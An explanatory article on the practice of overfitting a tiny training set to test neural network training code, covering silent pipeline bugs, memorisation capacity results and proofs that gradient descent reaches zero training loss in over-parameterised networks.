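# Overfitting a small training set to check a neural network training pipeline

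## What the check is and what it is meant to catch

The overfit check tests neural network training code before a full training run. People train the network on the same few examples over and over and watch the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. A network of ordinary size can memorise a few examples, so the loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the first thing to suspect is a fault in the pipeline, which covers everything from loading the data to updating the weights, including preprocessing, the model, the loss, the gradients, the optimiser and the metrics. The check usually takes minutes, while the full run may take days.

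### Ten images and a million weights

Suppose the task is to sort small photographs into ten classes. The small set (the examples used in the check) holds ten photographs with their correct labels. The network is a long formula with a million adjustable numbers in it, the weights. It takes in the pixel values of a photograph and returns ten scores, one per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

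p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_10))

The cross-entropy loss for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The training loss is the average over the ten photographs.

Before training, the weights are small random numbers, so all the scores are close to zero and each of the ten classes gets a probability of about 0.1. The loss therefore starts near −ln 0.1 = ln 10 = 2.30. It would be 0.69 if the correct class had a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it had a probability of 0.99. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, because softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1 from finite scores.

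Training lowers the loss through many small updates to the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each update moves every weight a little against its slope: new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope. The practitioner chooses the learning rate, which sets the step size. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is p − 1 for the correct class and p for each of the others, where p is the predicted probability of that class. At the start, the slope is −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the nine wrong ones, so an update pushes the correct score up and the rest down. These slopes shrink toward zero only as the correct class's p approaches 1. The backpropagation algorithm then computes the slopes for all the weights in the earlier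 layers.

In a full training run, each update uses a batch, a small group of examples drawn from a much larger collection. *Training Neural Networks, Part I* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2018), a lecture for Stanford's CS231n course on neural networks for images, describes the training loop in four steps: sample a batch, run it through the network to get the loss, compute the gradient, and update the weights. The overfit check keeps that loop but, in its simplest form, uses the same batch every time, so a short test exercises much of the real code.

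The same lecture gives a real example similar to the imagined one. The small set is the first 20 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network has one hidden layer of 50 units and about 154,000 weights. The loss starts at about 2.3, as expected for ten classes. After training with the simplest form of gradient descent, the loss is very small and the network labels all 20 images correctly.

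For that run, Li and colleagues switched off regularisation, which makes the training examples harder to fit but is meant to improve results on new ones. One common kind adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Another, dropout, sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Either can keep the training loss above zero even when the code is correct.

In this check, practitioners deliberately overfit a network, which they normally work hard to avoid. A network that has memorised ten photographs, for example, has a training error of zero, meaning it makes no mistakes on the examples it trained on. It is overfitted because its test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training, will be very high. The result of the check does not depend on test error.

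The network has a million weights and only 100 numbers to get right, ten scores for each of ten photographs. It is over-parameterised, meaning that it has many more weights than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. The loss floor is the lowest training loss that any set of weights could reach on the given examples, and it is often but not always zero. A global minimum is a set of weights whose training loss equals the floor. To pass the check, the optimiser has to bring the weights very close to a global minimum.

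### Why training code breaks quietly

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, argued in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that bugs in training code mostly don't stop the program with an error message. Most bugs in other programs do, as when the code passes a number to a function that expects text. With a bug in training code, the program typically runs to the end, the loss goes down, and the model is a bit worse than it should have been.

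In one of Karpathy's examples, a programmer mirrors training images left to right to get more variety but forgets to mirror the labels that depend on direction. The results can still look respectable, because the network can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. In another, an off-by-one indexing error gives a model that predicts the next item in a sequence that item as input. In a third, the programmer means to clip the gradients, which caps their size so that no single update is too large, but clips the loss instead. Any example whose loss is above the cap then has a gradient of zero, so training ignores the examples that the network gets most wrong.

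Faults can stay hidden because the parts of a network adapt to one another. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give an example in *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. It concerns the biases, which are weights that add a constant to a unit's total. A programmer writes their update by hand and leaves out the gradient, so each step only subtracts the learning rate. The biases then fall steadily whatever the data, but the other weights may compensate well enough that the fault doesn't show in the outputs.

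A second difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how well the model should do. If a network reaches 5% test error on a new task, that might be the best achievable result or a symptom of a bug. A high training error is also ambiguous, since the model may be too weak for the task or the software may be defective. Goodfellow and colleagues see two ways around this. One is to test a single part in isolation, as the gradient check does by comparing the slopes the code computes with slopes measured by nudging a weight and recalculating the loss. The other is to design a case so simple that the correct result is known beforehand. The overfit check is of this second kind, because a working pipeline should bring the loss on a set of, say, ten images nearly to zero.

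Applying softmax twice is a common bug that the check can catch. Many loss functions expect raw scores and apply softmax themselves. If the model has already applied it, the loss function applies it again, to numbers between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the loss is then lowest when the model outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns the 1 into e / (e + 9) = 0.23, so the loss cannot go below −ln 0.23, or about 1.46. No error message appears, and in a full training run someone could blame a loss stuck around 1.6 on a hard task. The difficulty of the task can't explain a loss that high on ten images that the network should have memorised.

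### Where the advice comes from

Researchers were recommending the check by 2012 as a follow-up to the gradient check. The gradient check confirms that the computed gradients are correct, and the second check confirms that gradient descent can overfit a small training set. The course CS231n, which Karpathy helped create, adopted the check early. Its notes give the advice in a section on sanity checks to run before learning, and that section is already listed in *cs231n Neural Networks Part 3 Learning and Evaluation* (2015), one reader's outline of the notes.

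Goodfellow and colleagues gave the reasoning a year later, under the heading "Fit a tiny dataset". Their smallest case is a single example, which a classifier can fit by setting only the biases of its output layer. For instance, raising the correct class's bias by 10 while the other nine scores stay at zero reduces the loss to about 0.0004. If a classifier can't learn to label one example, they write, there is usually "a software defect preventing successful optimization on the training set". They apply the same test to a network that should reproduce its input and to a generative model that should repeatedly produce copies of one example.

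The best-known wording dates from July 2018. Karpathy's *fave tweets wall*, a page of his collected posts, includes a list of the most common neural net mistakes that opens with "you didn't try to overfit a single batch first". The next three are forgetting to switch the network between training and evaluation modes, forgetting to clear the old gradients before computing new ones, and the double softmax described above. Unlike the others, the first item is a skipped test, and that test would have exposed at least the double softmax.

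Karpathy's 2019 essay recommends overfitting a single batch of only a few examples, perhaps as few as two. The practitioner adds layers or filters if the model is too small, and verifies that the loss reaches the lowest achievable value. A plot of labels against predictions should then show them aligned perfectly. If they aren't, Karpathy writes, "there is a bug somewhere and we cannot continue to the next stage".

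The essay has six stages: study the data, set up a full training and evaluation skeleton with some crude baselines, overfit, regularise, tune, and squeeze out the last gains. The check belongs to the second stage, after a test that the initial loss has the right value and a test that the model does worse when all its inputs are set to zero. The model at this point is deliberately simple, perhaps a linear classifier, because the purpose is to test the code. The third stage, "Overfit", uses the whole dataset to find a model large enough to reach a low training loss. In the fourth stage, the practitioner accepts a somewhat higher training loss to get better results on new data.

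People often confuse the small-set check with overfitting the full training set. Slides from the Czech Technical University summarise Karpathy's third stage as overfitting to a single batch. Notes by Lex's *Overfit First* sets the 2018 list beside a lesson by Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai, who in 2019 made overfitting the first of three steps to training a good model. Howard's step sounds closer to Karpathy's third stage than to a test of the code. The distinction matters for diagnosis, because a model that can't overfit 50,000 images may be too small, but size is rarely the reason it can't overfit ten.

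CS231n's later version loosened the check in a different way. Li, Krishna and Xu (2020), in *Training Neural Networks, Part 2*, made it the second of seven steps for choosing settings, right after checking the initial loss. Students should "try to train to 100% training accuracy" on about five to ten batches, adjusting the architecture, learning rate and initial weights until they succeed. This makes the check partly a search for settings that work. Perfect accuracy is also easier to reach than a low loss. A network with the double softmax can give the right class the highest probability for every image, and so score 100%, while its loss stays above 1.46.

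### How much each result proves

By the 2020s the check was standard classroom material, and claims about it had become more absolute. Hanna (2023), in slides for a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes it part of the first step of any project, using one batch or even one data point. According to Lightning AI's *Deep Learning Fundamentals*, a network should always reach 90–100% accuracy on a single batch. TU Berlin's *Common Debugging Patterns* has students run 1,000 updates on one batch and conclude that there is a bug if the loss hasn't reached roughly zero. The "usually" in Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier account is more accurate, because a correct pipeline can also fail the check. The learning rate may be too low for the number of updates allowed, or someone may have left a heavy penalty on the weights. Such a failure is a false alarm, while a false pass is when a faulty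 pipeline gets through.

A failed check is stronger evidence of a fault when correct pipelines rarely fail it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 newly written pipelines contain a fault, and that 40% of the faulty pipelines and 2% of the correct ones fail the check. Then 120 faulty pipelines and 14 correct ones fail, so a pipeline that fails has about a 90% chance of containing a fault. If 20% of the correct pipelines failed instead, there would be 140 false alarms, and fewer than half of the failures would come from faulty pipelines.

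A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. With the first set of figures, 866 pipelines pass and 180 of those are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 21%. That is worth a few minutes' work, but it leaves a substantial chance of a fault. The check can only rule out faults that would have stopped the loss from falling, and several of Karpathy's silent faults wouldn't. The clearest example is the leaked answer in the sequence model, which makes the examples easier to fit.

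So how strongly a failure suggests a bug depends on that 2%. For the figure to be that low in practice, some choice of weights must fit the small set, and gradient descent must be able to find it from a random start.

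## Whether the network has room for the answers

An optimiser can only find a perfect fit if one exists. For a small training set one nearly always does, and the easiest way to prove it is to choose the weights by hand. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proving that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs on any n different inputs, where d is how many numbers each input contains.

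### Building the weights by hand

The network computes

f(x) = w_1 · max(a·x − b_1, 0) + … + w_n · max(a·x − b_n, 0)

The term a·x is a single number, the sum of the input's entries, each multiplied by its weight in a. Each of the n hidden units subtracts its own threshold b from that number and applies the ReLU function, max(t, 0). A unit's value is therefore zero until a·x passes its threshold, then increases linearly. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an output weight w. The network has d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights.

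The first step is to choose a vector a so that no two inputs give the same a·x. Two different inputs x and x′ collide only if a·(x − x′) = 0, that is, if a is perpendicular to x − x′. The vectors perpendicular to x − x′ form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and a finite number of such subspaces can't fill the space, so a randomly drawn a avoids all of them with probability 1.

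Next, sort the examples by a·x and place the thresholds so that b_1 is below the smallest value, b_2 is between the smallest and the second smallest, and so on. The example with the smallest value then switches on unit 1 only, the next example switches on units 1 and 2, and the last one switches on all n.

The output weights now come from n equations, one per example. The first contains only w_1, the second contains w_1 and w_2, and each later equation adds one new unknown. The system is therefore triangular and can be solved one weight at a time, starting with w_1. Solving for w_i means dividing by the distance between example i's value and the threshold just below it. That distance is never zero, so a solution exists for any target outputs.

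Suppose three inputs have a·x equal to 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The hidden units then have these values:

| a·x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row gives 0.5·w_1 = 1, so w_1 = 2. The second gives 1.5·2 + 0.5·w_2 = 0, so w_2 = −6. The third gives 2.5·2 + 1.5·(−6) + 0.5·w_3 = 1, so w_3 = 10. The network now fits all three examples exactly. Between them, its outputs can be far from the labels, which are all 0 or 1. An input with a·x = 1.5 gets an output of 2, and one with a·x = 2.5 gets −2, but these errors don't matter for the overfit check.

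A classifier with ten classes needs ten scores per example. It can share a and the thresholds among the classes and give each class its own n output weights. For the 20 CIFAR-10 images in the Stanford lecture, this takes 3,072 + 20 + 200 = 3,292 weights, compared with about 154,000 in the lecture's network. Larger output weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the correct class scores 20 and the others score 0, the loss is about 0.00000002.

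The only condition is that the inputs differ. No weights can fit two identical inputs with different labels, so such pairs raise the lowest loss the network can reach. The network can fit nearly identical inputs with different labels perfectly, but only with very large weights. For example, if a·x is 1 for one input and 1.001 for the other, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0005, and the labels are 1 and 0, then the second output weight is −2,004.

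### Deeper networks and transformers

Few people train a network with one hidden unit for every example. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a network with k layers can memorize n examples with a number of units per layer proportional to n/k. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that with three layers, a width proportional to the square root of n is enough for most datasets.

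Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, constructed zero-loss weights for networks of any depth, again without gradient descent. They assume that each input contains more numbers than there are examples, and that every hidden layer is as wide as the input. They work backwards from the labels. At each layer they choose weights that keep the values in a range where the activation function is reversible, then calculate what the previous layer must produce. The first layer's weights then have to satisfy a set of linear equations with more unknowns than examples, which has an exact solution unless one input is a weighted sum of the others.

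Even a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a handful of images. With ten photographs of 3,072 numbers each, it has far more weights than examples. But on a table with five columns, a linear model with a single output has only six weights, five for the columns and one bias, and it normally can't fit 100 arbitrary yes-or-no labels. The overfit check would then fail even if the code were correct.

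Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) proved in *Next-token prediction capacity* that a single-layer transformer can also fit its training data. Their proof is similar to Zhang and colleagues'. With suitable weights, the attention part of the network turns each distinct sequence into a different number. The hidden layer turns those numbers into vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, and the output weights are found by solving a linear system.

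Their result covers a harder task than most overfit checks, because the network has to reproduce an arbitrary set of next-token probabilities for each sequence. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each set contains 50,256 free numbers. Fitting 128 sequences takes at least 6.4 million weights. GPT-2's smallest version has about 124 million, and the usual check requires only one correct token after each sequence.

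### Networks that learned meaningless labels

In experiments that became better known than their proof, Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random class, then trained standard networks on the result with the same settings as before. A random label is unrelated to what is in the photograph, so a network can get it right only by memorising it. All the networks memorised the labels almost perfectly. Inception and AlexNet, in the table, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

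| Network | Weights | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

Accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and their loss began to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs. The researchers suggested that this was because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task.

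For the images in the last row of the table, the hand-built construction would need 50,000 hidden units, while the trained network had only 512. The trained network could use fewer because each of its units had its own weights for all 2,352 input numbers, whereas the units in the construction share one set.

In 2016 it was news that such networks could fit random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) tested how large a network has to be to do so. Attri and Guth used a network with three convolutional layers and one hidden layer, and varied its width from a sixteenth to eight times that of a base design. They trained it on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels, random labels or random pixels. They ran each combination twice, once with a fixed batch size and learning rate and once with both increased in proportion to the training set. Each of the 240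 runs ended when the network classified every training example correctly or after 100 passes through the training set.

The width needed grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, with these exponents:

| Data | Fixed batch size and learning rate | Both growing with the training set |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

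With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of examples requires a network about 1.3 times as wide, and with 0.7, about 1.6 times as wide. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 means that weights grow in proportion to examples, as one would expect if each example took up a fixed amount of room. The exponent was slightly below 0.5 for random labels and at or above it for random pixels. True labels mostly needed the least room, presumably because pictures of the same class share features that the network can reuse.

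These exponents are rough. Attri and Guth ran each combination only once, and a network that hadn't finished fitting the data after 100 passes may have been slow to train rather than too small. Their smallest training set was also about three times the size of the largest set people normally use for this check. Still, fitting real labels doesn't seem to take a larger network than fitting random ones, so an estimate based on random labels should, if anything, be too large.

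### A rule for judging size

The number of weights is only a rough measure of how many labels a network can memorise. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise the labels of N sequences with roughly √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided the vectors representing different tokens aren't too close together. They also cite a 1997 result by Sontag that memorisation requires at least (N − 1)/2 weights when inputs may be arbitrarily close.

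A construction for ReLU networks in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) helps explain how about a thousand weights could hold a million labels. Yang and Yang write the labels of a block of examples as binary strings, join the strings into one very long integer, and store the integer in the weights. Later layers read the labels back out. This only works if a weight can hold that many digits, and in real training a weight usually has 16 or 32 bits.

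Bits are a better unit than weights for judging whether a network has room for the answers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses the standard formula for the information in n random labels with V equally likely options, which is n × log2 V bits. A yes-or-no label carries 1 bit and a choice among ten classes carries about 3.3, so labeling ten photographs with one of ten classes each takes about 33 bits.

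A counting argument gives the minimum number of weights a network needs to be able to fit every possible labeling of its training set. If each of n examples can have any of V labels, there are V^n possible labelings, and each needs a different setting of the weights. A network with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) settings, so P must be at least n × log2 V / 16. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) applies a version of this argument to transformers.

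Trained networks store far fewer than 16 bits per weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. As the data grew, the amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may miss the best weights.

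Other measurements are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest transformers they could find that memorised a list of random facts stored about 2.0 to 2.2 bits per weight. In the largest case, a one-layer model with about 320,000 weights stored 49,920 facts, or roughly 700,000 bits. Song and Ye got only 0.785 bits per weight from their small transformers. Part of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly each team trained its models. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width needed to memorise the facts grew much faster with the number of facts.

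The disagreement makes little difference to the overfit check. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, each token carries at most log2 50,257 = 15.6 bits, so a training set of 128 tokens carries at most about 2,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 124-million-weight model can hold about 445 million bits, more than 200,000 times as much as it needs. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, it can hold nearly 50,000 times as much as it needs.

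Small models need more care because memorising slows down well before the network is full. In Song and Ye's experiments, memorising random labels took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes, where f is the fraction of the capacity in use. That is about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. A cautious rule is to use no more than a tenth of the lowest capacity estimate, which means having at least about 13 weights for every bit in the labels. Ten photographs in ten classes then need about 430 weights, a thousand photographs about 43,000, and 128 tokens about 26,000. Only weights that the optimiser can change count towards the total.

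The rule is a little stricter than it has to be. Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer had about 7 weights per bit and still learned 99.34% of its random labels. But a network with enough room can still fail to fit its labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained a network with 5.7 million weights, about 34 per bit, on CIFAR-10 with every label drawn at random. The network reached 99.99% training accuracy with stochastic gradient descent but averaged only 30.21% with the Adam optimiser, even though training could run for up to 500 passes. Since the network had room for a nearly perfect fit, the problem with Adam was in finding one.

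## Why gradient descent finds a perfect fit

Gradient descent uses only the slopes at the current weights, so training stalls wherever all the slopes are zero. If the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), the slopes would all be zero only at the bottom, and gradient descent would find a perfect fit whenever one existed. A neural network's loss isn't convex and can have local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though much lower loss exists at distant weights.

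### A perfect fit that training misses

A network with two weights can show the problem. It takes a single number x and returns max(w_1·x, 0) + max(w_2·x, 0). The small training set has two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, and the correct output for both is 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The weights w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1 fit both examples exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

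Suppose training starts from w_1 = 0.3 and w_2 = 0.2. Both units respond to x = 1, but both return zero for x = −1. Small changes to the weights don't alter that zero, so the example x = −1 contributes nothing to the gradient. Training raises the two weights until they add up to 1, which fits the example x = 1, and then stops with a loss of 0.5, even though the code is correct.

Extra units make such a start rare. If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, two weights have the same sign in half of all runs. Ten weights all have the same sign in about 0.2% of runs, and 20 weights in about two runs per million. Extra width therefore makes the network easier to train, and also gives it more capacity to fit the answers.

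Zhang and colleagues had shown in experiments that training fits even random labels. In 2018 Li and Liang proved that training a network with one hidden layer can reach a given target loss, but the width their proof required grew as that target shrank, so it didn't show that any network of fixed size would reach zero loss.

### Following the predictions

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough. Their network has m hidden units:

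f(x) = (1/√m) · [a_1 · max(w_1·x, 0) + … + a_m · max(w_m·x, 0)]

Each w_r has one weight for every number in the input, and these weights start as random draws from a standard normal distribution. Each a_r is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Every input has norm 1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors over n examples.

Du and colleagues tracked the network's n predictions, whereas much of the earlier work had tried to track its weights. Here u_i is the network's current output on example i, and y_i is the correct output. They first took the limit of very small steps, in which the weights move continuously and time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

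The derivation has three steps. In the first, each example pushes on the weights. Example j moves the weights of unit r at the rate

(y_j − u_j) · a_r · x_j / √m

if the unit is active on example j, meaning that w_r·x_j is above zero. Otherwise it doesn't move them at all.

The second step works out what this does to the prediction for example i. A push along x_j changes w_r·x_i in proportion to x_i·x_j, and the change reaches the output only if unit r is also active on example i. It then picks up another factor of a_r/√m, and a_r times a_r is always 1. Adding up all the units gives

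du_i/dt = H_i1 · (y_1 − u_1) + … + H_in · (y_n − u_n)

H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of hidden units active on both example i and example j)

or, for all the predictions at once, du/dt = H(t)(y − u). The table H is the Gram matrix. Its entry H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on examples i and j, and it measures how much correcting example j moves the prediction for example i. Deeper networks obey the same equation, with gradients taken over all the layers.

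The third step concerns the squared error, |y − u|², which is the sum of the squares of the n errors. It changes at the rate −2(y − u)ᵀH(y − u). H has n eigenvectors, which are patterns of error that H multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. Each pattern fades at a rate set by its eigenvalue. H is a Gram matrix, so its eigenvalues are never negative and the squared error can't grow. If the smallest eigenvalue also stays above some positive number throughout training, every pattern of error fades exponentially.

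### Why the Gram matrix hardly changes

H depends on the weights only through which units are active on which examples. At the start, the share of units active on two given examples is close to the probability that a single random unit is active on both. H(0) is therefore close to a fixed matrix, H∞, which depends only on the inputs. Du and colleagues prove that its smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. With a width of order (n²/λ0²) · log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least three quarters of λ0 with probability 1 − δ.

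A unit switches on or off for an example only when w_r·x_i crosses zero. That number starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution, so it is usually not very close to zero. If each unit's weights move by at most R, only units that started within R of zero can switch, and these are at most a fraction of about 0.8R of all units. When R is of order δλ0/n², so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2.

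The remaining question is how far the weights move. Each push carries the factor 1/√m, so a single unit moves less in a wider network, although all the units together change the predictions just as fast. The pushes also fade as the errors do, which makes the total distance finite. It is at most of order

√n · |y − u(0)| / (√m · λ0)

The argument looks circular, since the weights stay close because the errors fade and the errors fade because the weights stay close. Du and colleagues get around this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the weights do travel the distance R, and consider the first moment at which that happens. Until then the errors were fading fast enough to keep the distance below R, provided m is large enough, so the moment never comes. The result is

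|y − u(t)|² ≤ exp(−λ0·t) · |y − u(0)|²

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start. Training the output weights as well gives the same rate, with slightly more width. For ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate η of order λ0/n², each update multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2.

This hardly depends on the labels, because λ0 is computed from the inputs alone and the theorem assumes only that the labels aren't enormous. This agrees with the experiments in which networks memorised random labels.

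### Two examples at an angle

For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, H∞ is easy to write down. A random unit is active on a given input half the time, so both diagonal entries are 1/2. The directions in which a unit is active on both inputs form a wedge of angle π − θ out of a full circle of 2π. The off-diagonal entry is therefore

h = cos θ · (π − θ) / (2π)

which is the formula that Satpathi and Srikant (2021), in *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks*, give for inputs of any length, extended by a constant entry to allow for biases.

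The two error patterns are (1, 1), where both predictions are too low by the same amount, and (1, −1), where one is too low and the other too high. Their eigenvalues are 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h. If the predictions start near zero, two examples with the same label produce the first pattern, and two examples with labels of 1 and −1 produce the second.

| Angle | h | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Time, opposite labels | Time, equal labels |
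|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.361 | 0.139 | 0.861 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.035 | 0.965 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.0029 | 0.997 | 175 | 0.50 |

Near-duplicate inputs with equal labels train about twice as fast as perpendicular inputs, because every correction to one also corrects the other. Near-duplicates with opposite labels train much more slowly, because each correction nearly cancels the other. At a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the error on an opposite-label pair a hundredfold takes about 90 updates at 90 degrees, 1,300 at 10 degrees and 16,000 at 1 degree. A higher learning rate reduces these counts, but above a limit of about 2 (2 divided by the largest eigenvalue), the error shared by both inputs grows with each update instead of shrinking. Even at a learning rate of 1, the pair at 1 degree needs about 1,600 updates.

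The closest pair also matters most in larger sets. Satpathi and Srikant proved that for inputs of a given length, the smallest eigenvalue is at most proportional to the smallest angle between any two inputs, and falls below that by no more than a factor of about √log n. Two consecutive video frames could therefore make a correct pipeline look broken, but only if their labels differ. Raw photographs are also closer in angle than they look because their pixel values are all positive. Subtracting the average image widens the angles between them.

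### How wide is wide enough

The condition R' < R, where R' is the distance the weights travel, gives a width of order n^6/(λ0^4 δ^3). For ten examples, with λ0 and δ both equal to 0.1, that is 10^13 hidden units, ignoring constant factors. If the closest pair of examples were 1 degree apart, λ0 would be at most 0.0029 and the width would rise by a factor of more than a million. The network in the Stanford lecture fitted 20 photographs with only 50 hidden units.

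Du and colleagues said they used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected better ones to reduce the required width. Their experiments suggested that a much smaller width was enough. They trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, for which the n^6 factor in the required width is 10^18 on its own. As the width grew, training got faster, fewer units switched and the weights stayed closer to their starting values, as the proof predicts.

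Later proofs covered deeper networks and lowered the powers of n in the required width. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the Gram matrix argument to networks with H layers. The width it requires grows exponentially with depth for plain networks but only as H² for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks, and *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced the power of n in their required width from 24 to 8. In the table, L is the number of hidden layers and φ is the smallest distance between two inputs.

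| Result | Network | Width, leaving out constants and logarithms | Power of n alone, for ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | One hidden layer, ReLU | n^6 / λ0^4 | 10^6 |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | Deep residual, smooth activation | n^4 · H² | 10^4 |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n^24 · L^12 / φ^8 | 10^24 |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | n^8 · L^12 / φ^4 | 10^8 |

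The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the proofs make different assumptions about the data, and the 2019 residual result also depends on an eigenvalue that the table leaves out. All four results are for gradient descent on the whole training set. With random batches, the power of n in Zou and Gu's result rises to 17, which is one reason to repeat the same batch in the overfit check.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gave a milder condition. As *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) summarises it, gradient descent converges exponentially when the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of training examples. For the Stanford network that square root is about 390, which by this rule is more than enough for 20 images. The rule leaves out constants and the geometry of the inputs, but it is the first of these conditions that an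 ordinary overfit check would meet.

### Letting the weights move

These proofs rely on the weights staying close to their starting values, which researchers call lazy training. The network then behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights, with features fixed by the random start. Networks in ordinary use change their features a great deal during training, so lazy training can't fully explain why they fit their data.

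A different argument uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which doesn't require the loss to be convex. A loss L satisfies the condition if, for some positive number μ, the sum of its squared slopes is at least μ·L at every setting of the weights. The slopes can then all be zero only where the loss is zero, so there are no local minima with a higher loss. If training is treated as continuous in time, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes, so it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μt).

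For the loss above, the sum of the squared slopes is (y − u)ᵀH(y − u), which is at least 2L times the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix H. Any fixed positive number that this eigenvalue stays above throughout training can therefore serve as μ, even if the weights move far and H changes completely.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin developed this argument for over-parameterised networks. According to Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, they showed that the condition holds outside certain singular regions. A network with one weight in each of two layers has such a region. Without an activation function, and with a single example x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is

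L = ½ (w_1·w_2 − 1)²

The sum of the squared slopes is 2(w_1² + w_2²)·L. The loss is zero all along the curve w_1·w_2 = 1, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. The condition fails only near w_1 = w_2 = 0, where the slopes vanish but the loss is 0.5. Training that starts from w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = −0.5 converges to that point. Training from a random start escapes it, because w_2 almost never exactly equals −w_1, but a start close to the line w_2 = −w_1 can lead to a long plateau first.

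Wang shows a similar result for much larger networks. If one layer near the output is wide enough, every point where the slopes are all zero is a perfect fit, except possibly for points in a set of weights with zero volume. Gradient descent can still approach that set from outside, as in the example with two weights, so Wang doesn't claim that it always reaches zero loss.

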